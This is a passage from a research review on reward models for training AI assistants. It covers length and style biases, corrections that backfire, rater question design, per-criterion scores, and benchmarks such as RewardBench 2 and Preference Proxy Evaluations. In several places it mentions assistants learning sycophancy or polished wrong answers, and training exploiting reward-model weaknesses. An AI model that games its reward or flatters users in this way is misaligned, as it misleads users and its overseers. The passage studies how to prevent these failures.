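The paper also tested a published correction that estimates the usual reward at each length and subtracts it. Across all prompts together, the correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the stronger reward models favoured short answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. The same-prompt result matters more because an assistant's answer is compared with its other answers to the same prompt.

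The paper also surveys 30 published works on correcting such biases and finds that none reports enough to rule out this kind of side effect. It recommends training or selecting answers with the corrected reward model, starting from at least two assistants, and measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user each time.

### Better on hard pairs, worse on easy ones

Wang, Donoway and Murfet corrected a reward model by changing how much each training pair counts. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the Skywork pairs, then sampled many slightly altered versions of it. If the versions that fit a training pair well also do well on certain test pairs, giving that training pair more weight should improve results on those test pairs. They call this relationship a susceptibility. They used the susceptibilities to calculate weights for the training pairs that should make the reward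 model worse on the easy part of RM-Bench, where the better-formatted answer is right, and better on the hard part, where it is wrong. Then they retrained the model with these weights.

| Training pairs | Easy | Same style | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Weights aimed at difficulty | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Weights aimed at difficulty within each subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |
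| Weights based on length alone | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The first three rows are averages over five training runs. The last row comes from a single run, in which the uncorrected model scored 87.6%, 70.0%, 42.0% and 74.0%. In that run, the weights aimed at difficulty raised the score on the hard part from 42.0% to 54.3% and lowered the score on the easy part from 87.6% to 74.0%, so the averages and the single run agree fairly closely.

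The correction raised accuracy by 14 points on hard pairs and lowered it by 14 on easy ones. Accuracy hardly changed on pairs where both answers had the same style, which are the best test here of whether the reward model can tell right from wrong. The model had stopped using style as a cue but had not learned any more facts. The trade could still be worthwhile, because training will push an assistant toward polished wrong answers if they score well, so errors on hard pairs probably do more harm than errors on easy ones.

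As a side effect, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the easy version of RM-Bench's harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The researchers traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The long answers had won because they answered the question, but the method treated these pairs as examples of length bias and reversed the labels of 27% of them. When the researchers restored the normal weight of those pairs, accuracy recovered to 83.0% and the gain on hard pairs remained.

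The same weights worked about as well on smaller and larger models of the same family, which suggests that the problem is largely in the data. They helped a Llama model much less. RM-Bench was used both to set the target and to measure the result, so the gain may be smaller on other tests. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips.

Editing a finished reward model takes less computation than retraining it. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) adjust only the last layer, and choose which features to correct by checking which ones influence the scores on a new set of answers. Across five reward models, average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% and 54.5% for two methods that retrain the model. Assistants trained on one of the edited reward models were less wordy and less sycophantic,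 and an AI judge found no clear loss of quality. So corrections don't always backfire, although an AI judge that favors confident writing could miss an increase in the assistants' confidence.

### How much of this is the question's fault?

None of these experiments varied the rater question, and in most of them it's hard to say that there was one.

| Study | Where the training labels came from | What people were asked |
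|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Skywork v0.2, mostly pairs that AI models generated | Which response they preferred, on the test pairs only |
| Wang, Donoway and Murfet | The same dataset | Nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | The same dataset for learning the edits, and various others for the reward models | Nothing |
| Fein and colleagues | Various, including pairs that people and AI systems curated together | Nothing, as answer keys decided what was right |
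| *Reward Bias Substitution* (main experiment) | Pairs that people and AI systems curated together | Nothing |

Sharma and colleagues analysed choices that human raters had already made, so they couldn't compare the effects of asking raters different questions.

The evidence suggests that the preference question does not cause every bias in reward models. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people which response they preferred, people mostly rejected the longer answer and the one with more jargon. A reward model trained on those labels should learn to penalize length and jargon. The preference question more plausibly explains the bias toward lists, since people's preference for lists was about as strong as the reward models' bias. If that preference reflects taste, asking about accuracy instead might remove some of it. The bias against long answers in newer reward models seems to come from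 developers' efforts to remove the opposite bias.

We can at least use the earlier worked example to compare the remedies. The table shows how much weight the reward model puts on polish relative to its reading of the content, with the model's own checking noise again set to 1. In the balanced pairs, polish and accuracy are uncorrelated, but raters don't know this and judge as they usually do.

| Labels | Ordinary pairs | Balanced pairs |
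|---|---|---|
| Layperson, preference | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Layperson, accuracy | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Expert, preference | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Expert, accuracy | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Verified | 0.48 | 0 |

With lay raters, changing the question reduces the reward model's weight on polish far more than balancing the pairs does, because most of that weight comes from the raters. With verified labels, polish can't sway a rater, and balancing the pairs removes all the remaining weight. The numbers are invented, and changing the question would probably help less in practice, since Hosking and colleagues' raters didn't fully separate accuracy from general quality.

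Designers sometimes balance the data in another way, by dropping or reweighting pairs until the longer answer wins only half the time. This counters length bias from every source, including raters' taste. It also discards or downweights pairs in which the longer answer deserved to win, such as those where a helpful answer beat a refusal.

For the statin question, a designer could avoid teaching the reward model to favor polish by writing a right answer and a wrong one, each in a plain and a polished version, and pairing every right version with every wrong one. If the FDA's list decides the labels, the polished answer is preferred in exactly half of the pairs that differ in polish. Pairs about how strongly to warn the user still need a rater, and a rater who likes polish can reintroduce the bias.

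## Training and testing on more than one kind of label

A designer who labels some pairs from the FDA's list and sends the rest to raters mixes two kinds of label in one dataset, and ordinary training combines them into one score. Designers can keep the two separate by training a score for each quality, or by including the criterion in the reward model's input. They can also build each pair around a stated principle, so they know the reason for each preference. It also helps to test on each kind of label separately, because a reward model can do well on one and badly on another.

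### A separate score for each quality

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA's predecessor to the HelpSteer3 dataset, collected both ratings and preferences for the same answers. Three to five raters read each prompt with its two answers. They rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers dropped pairs on which raters disagreed widely or their preferences cancelled out, which left 7,118 pairs.

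A reward model trained on the ratings learns to predict each rating, so it can score an answer 4 for correctness and 1 for coherence. To train on the preferences, the researchers tried the usual loss and a version that multiplies it by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. The table gives scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

| Training labels | RewardBench |
|---|---|
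| All five ratings | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness rating, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters little if training uses all the information in the labels, and that the two formats complement each other. RewardBench has 2,985 test items, so score differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

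The experiment is better evidence about the format of the labels than about the question raters are asked. The preference instructions told raters to put following the prompt first, correctness second, formatting third and clarity last, and to search the internet when unsure of a fact. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, so both formats recorded nearly the same judgment. When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. "Slightly better" was reserved for pairs with no difference in correctness, so many of these preferences were presumably about formatting, clarity or length.

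Raters also wrote down their reasons. A language model classified 61% of these explanations as discussing correctness and only 6% as discussing style, such as friendliness or persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the instructions kept raters focused on substance. But a rater who believes an answer is accurate because of its style will write that it was accurate, so the explanations can't rule out the influence of style. The explanations didn't help in training either, as a model that learned to write one before choosing scored 88.1, while a model of the same type that learned only the choice scored 90.0.

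### Adding the scores up

Separate scores show why an answer did well, but an assistant can deliver only one answer, so somebody has to combine them. Suppose an accuracy score puts statin answer A ahead by 2.20, and a preference score trained on lay raters puts answer B ahead by 0.85, the same gaps as in the earlier example with pharmacists and lay raters. If w is the weight on accuracy, A's overall lead is

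2.20w − 0.85(1 − w)

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on preference | A's lead | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.54 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.09 | B |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.07 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.67 | A |

The winner changes at a weight of about 0.28. Neither set of labels contains that number, so the designers have to choose it.

The effect of equal weights depends on the scale of each score. Tripling the preference scores would leave every pair ranked the same way, but B would then win at equal weights, and A would need an accuracy weight above 0.54 to win. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed scale. The best model in HelpSteer2-Preference gave RewardBench answers scores between −33.5 and 2.7. Scores from models trained on ratings are easier to combine because they mostly stay between 0 and 4, and each number has a stated meaning.

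Designers could avoid choosing weights by estimating them from raters' overall preferences, but this would reproduce the raters' trade-offs, including any excess weight on polish. They could also replace the weighted sum with a rule that rejects any answer below a minimum accuracy and ranks the rest by preference. Polish could then no longer make up for a false claim, as it can in a sum. The designers would still have to set the minimum, and a reply such as "Please ask your pharmacist" would easily meet it.

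The right weights may also differ between prompts. Most designers would want accuracy to outweigh everything else in an answer about a drug interaction, but a poem may contain no factual claims to check.

### Telling the reward model which criterion applies

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) kept a single reward model but added the criterion to its input. To test whether the model used the criterion, they had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of answers in which the winner depends entirely on it. In one example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer covering nutrition and history wins if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and the answer covering the economics of the pizza business wins if the criterion is economic impact.

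Every pair appears once with each criterion, and the preferred response reverses, so a model that ignores the criterion scores 50%. The dataset has about 10,000 such reversals for training and 1,000 for testing. People who judged 100 samples without seeing the labels agreed with the labels 97% of the time.

The table compares an ordinary reward model based on Mistral 7B with a version that the researchers trained further, partly on reversal pairs. The last two columns show results on a separate dataset, Preference Bench, to which the researchers added an instruction to rate poor answers higher. A model that follows this instruction should reverse its choices.

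| Model | Reversal pairs, no criterion | Reversal pairs, with criterion | Preference Bench, no added criterion | Preference Bench, told to favour bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 89.4% | 50.5% |
| After further training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 91.3% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 50.2% | 90.1% | 85.4% | 30.9% |

The ordinary reward model usually applied the criterion when it favoured one of two reasonable answers, but the criterion had much less effect when it conflicted with the model's general standard of quality. Even the retrained model's score fell only to 29.3%, whereas fully following the instruction would have lowered it to about 9%. On real human choices from Chatbot Arena, the same instruction lowered the score from 77.2% to 51.8%, which means the model's choices were nearly unrelated to either the instruction or the original preference.

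This matters for accuracy because a false but polished answer creates the same kind of conflict. A designer might tell the reward model to judge only accuracy and find that layout still affects the score. As with a human rater, the instruction also can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

Pitis and colleagues also prove a limit on the total error. If a reward model has to work out the right criterion for itself, then

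error in the score gap ≤ error under the right criterion + change caused by using the wrong one

Suppose A's true lead on accuracy is 2.20. The model gives A a lead of 1.50 when set to judge accuracy, but puts B ahead by 0.85 when set to judge lay preference. If the system uses the lay-preference score for a user who wants accuracy, the error is 3.05, of which 0.70 is the model's error in judging accuracy and 2.35 comes from using the wrong criterion. In a case like this, the designers would gain more by recording what the user wanted than by collecting better labels.

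The criterion can also be a description of a person. The researchers invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. They then had it write a new profile from 32 of those choices. The retrained model correctly predicted the users' other choices 76% of the time when given the new profiles, compared with 80% when given the original profiles and 53% when given no profile. A similar method might distinguish people who want a short answer about statins from people who want the pharmacology. But the users here were simulated, and a profile based on uninformed choices would describe what the user prefers while uninformed.

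### Pairs built from stated principles

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, started from principles and built pairs to fit them. Their starting data was 905,000 posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where the more upvoted answer won. They added further types of pair:

- For relevance, an answer to the question beats an answer to a related question.
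- For groundedness, a ChatGPT answer written with search results beats one written without them, and an answer based on relevant passages beats one based on irrelevant passages.
- For truthfulness, an answer beats a version in which ChatGPT has replaced its facts with believable falsehoods.
- For thoroughness, a combination of the two most upvoted answers beats a less popular answer.

The truthfulness pairs are the closest to accuracy labels. No rater has to decide which answer is better, because the worse one was made by corrupting a claim in a good answer. This works only if the original claim was true, since corrupting a false claim might correct it.

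The researchers trained a small model (about 220 million parameters) on successively larger mixtures. They compared its choices with the majority choice of at least three human judges on answers to difficult research questions.

| Training pairs | Agreement with human judges |
|---|---|
| Upvotes | 38.3% |
| Plus relevance | 34.2% |
| Plus search results | 56.5% |
| Plus corrupted facts and irrelevant passages | 65.9% |
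| Plus combined answers | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 as judge, for comparison | 65.4% |

(GPT-4 also declared a tie on 8.9% of pairs.)

Being given the principle behind each pair seems to have helped a very small model match a much larger one. But the biggest gain came when the training data first included AI-written answers. AI models also wrote the test answers, so some of the gain may come from the similar style of the training and test answers.

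Adding the truthfulness pairs, with their corrupted answers, made the model worse at favouring answers written with search results when it could see those results itself. Its accuracy on this test fell from 69.5% to 22.8%, then recovered to 73.7% once the researchers added the pairs with irrelevant passages. The drop probably happened because the corrupted answers had been made from answers written with search results, which taught the model to distrust that style even though the pairs followed their principle exactly.

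Rosset and colleagues also removed types of pair for which human annotators chose the intended winner less than 70% of the time. This is a sensible check for badly made pairs, but if an error is too subtle for annotators to notice, the check could also remove the pairs that would train a reward model to detect it.

The finished model returns a single score, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. They know which principle each training pair represents, but they can't tell from a low score which principle an answer violated. The principles are also still weighted against each other, and the weights depend on how many pairs of each type are in the mixture and how large a score gap is required for each type in training.

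### Why a held-out test can miss the problem

Developers usually set aside some labelled pairs, train the reward model on the rest and measure how often it predicts the held-out labels. This reveals whether the model has merely memorised its training pairs, but not whether the training and test labels share a bias.

In the earlier worked example, laypeople who were asked which statin answer was more accurate picked B, the polished but wrong one, 82% of the time. On a test made up entirely of such pairs and labelled by the same kind of rater, a reward model that always picked the wrong answer would score 82%, and one that always picked the true answer would score 18%. The designers need labels from a source with different errors, such as an answer key.

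AI-generated labels can have the same problem. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with one from Skywork on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench. Skywork's model led by at most 2.2 points where people had supplied the correct labels, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 did. Skywork's training data included pairs that GPT-4 had judged, so its model may have learned patterns particular to GPT-4's judgments in addition to what makes a good answer.

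### Human votes beside verified answers

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built Preference Proxy Evaluations, a test with both kinds of label. One part has 16,038 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, voted on by 6,120 people. The other has 2,555 prompts from tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions, each with 32 AI answers that the researchers could check automatically. For the comparison below, they paired correct answers with incorrect ones to the same prompt.

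They then used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. The last column gives the trained models' Elo-style ratings. Llama 3.1 8B had a rating of 1178 before this training.

| Reward model | Matches human votes | Picks the correct answer | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
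| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |
| Simple length baseline | 59.8% | 46% | Not trained |

The baseline in the last row favours longer answers. It matched human votes more often than three of the trained reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, but did worse than chance at picking correct answers. On pairs where people had voted for the shorter answer, it matched their vote only 6% of the time. A developer who tested it only against human votes might have mistaken it for a mediocre reward model.

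OffsetBias, by contrast, was second best of the nine at picking correct answers but second worst at matching votes. The assistant trained with it came fourth.

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes best predicted the assistants' ratings after training. Calculated from the overall scores in the table, the correlation with those ratings is 0.71 for matching votes and 0.60 for picking correct answers. With only nine reward models, this difference could easily be due to chance. Leaving out Athene 70B, which was best on everything, lowers the correlations to 0.55 and 0.33. Some of the researchers had also built the Athene models, though the votes that ranked the assistants were blind.

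The choice of outcome favours the human-vote test because the ratings after training are also based on votes on Chatbot Arena, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from there. If users like long answers, a reward model that scores long answers highly can do well on the vote test and then produce an assistant that wins votes. If the researchers had ranked the assistants by how many questions they answered correctly, the verified test might have been the better predictor. When they adjusted the final ratings for style, the vote test became slightly less predictive, while the verified test's correlations stayed the same.

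A reward model's score in its weakest subject was often more informative than its average score. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. This is another reason to report separate scores, since a good average can hide one kind of prompt on which polished errors score higher than correct answers.

### What RewardBench 2 changed

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) moved further towards accuracy, arguing that human preferences are too subjective to be a target for the skills they wanted to test. About 70% of their 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them already. In most of the test, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

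Reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new test than on the original RewardBench, and the best one scored about 77% when the new test came out. The format accounts for part of the drop. If a reward model scores the correct answer above any single wrong answer 92% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it scores the correct answer above all three wrong answers only 78% of the time.

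A new section called Ties uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Ordinary pairs can't test this because one answer must be labelled better than the other. For the statin question, this kind of test could show whether a reward model gives two correct answers similar scores or scores the one with headings much higher.

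Malik and colleagues report that scores on their test strongly predicted how well a reward model worked in best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, the scores were useful but not sufficient. An assistant trained with a high-scoring reward model could still do much worse if that model came from a different family of language models than the assistant did, so a developer can't simply pick the top-ranked reward model.

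Neither benchmark includes informed user labels. The Arena voters chose after reading the answers, without finding out whether they were right. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether an answer meets a standard that the researchers or their AI judges could apply. A reward model could rank first on both without anyone knowing whether it predicts what a statin user would want after reading the FDA's page.

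### The same pairs under different questions

To compare the rater questions directly, researchers would keep the prompts and answers fixed. One group of raters would say which answer is more accurate, another which they prefer, and a third which they prefer after learning the facts. The researchers would then train one reward model on each set of labels and test all three models on verified answers, ordinary preferences and informed preferences. Each model would probably do well on its own kind of label, so its results on the other two would be the most informative.

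HelpSteer2-Preference has part of the necessary data, because the same raters gave each answer a correctness rating and then stated a preference. Its main comparison includes a model trained on helpfulness ratings alone but none trained on correctness ratings alone. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on judgments of correctness and another on general preferences, but the two sets of labels came from different data.

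Researchers who reuse the HelpSteer2 labels will probably find small differences, because the preference instructions already give correctness high priority. Pairs like the statin one, where the more polished answer is false, would show larger differences. Such pairs may be rare in a random sample, so researchers would have to look for them or write them.

### Questions without an answer key

The tests above work best when somebody can look up the answer. Some questions, such as how strong a warning to give, depend partly on values. Others have a factual answer that nobody knows yet, such as whether a newly approved drug interacts with grapefruit juice.

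One option is to let AI systems judge. For its factuality questions, RewardBench 2 has two language models independently judge whether each answer is accurate and keeps only the labels on which both agree. This filters out many individual mistakes. If each judge is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 75% of answers, and only 3% of those labels are wrong.

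Now suppose that 10% of answers contain a confident falsehood that fools both judges, and that their mistakes on the rest are independent. Each judge is still right on 85% of answers overall. They now agree on 91% of answers, but 11% of the agreed labels are wrong. A designer without an answer key would see the higher agreement as an improvement.

Adding a third AI system to check the first two raises the same question about the third. Designers can end this regress only by testing a judge against something other than another judge's opinion. They could use questions with known answers and assume that a judge that does well on those will also do well on questions with unknown answers. Preference Proxy Evaluations gives a reason for caution: with the better of two sets of instructions, Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer 86% of the time in mathematics but only 54% of the time in programming.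 Newer systems may be better at both, but designers still have to measure their reliability on questions similar to the ones the systems will judge.

For the newly approved drug, a designer can at least check whether any evidence exists. Under the HelpSteer2 instructions, raters should prefer the answer that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. So a rater who searches the literature and finds no trial can mark down an answer that says the juice is completely safe, without knowing whether it is. If a trial later shows an interaction, the designers can replace that label with a verified one.
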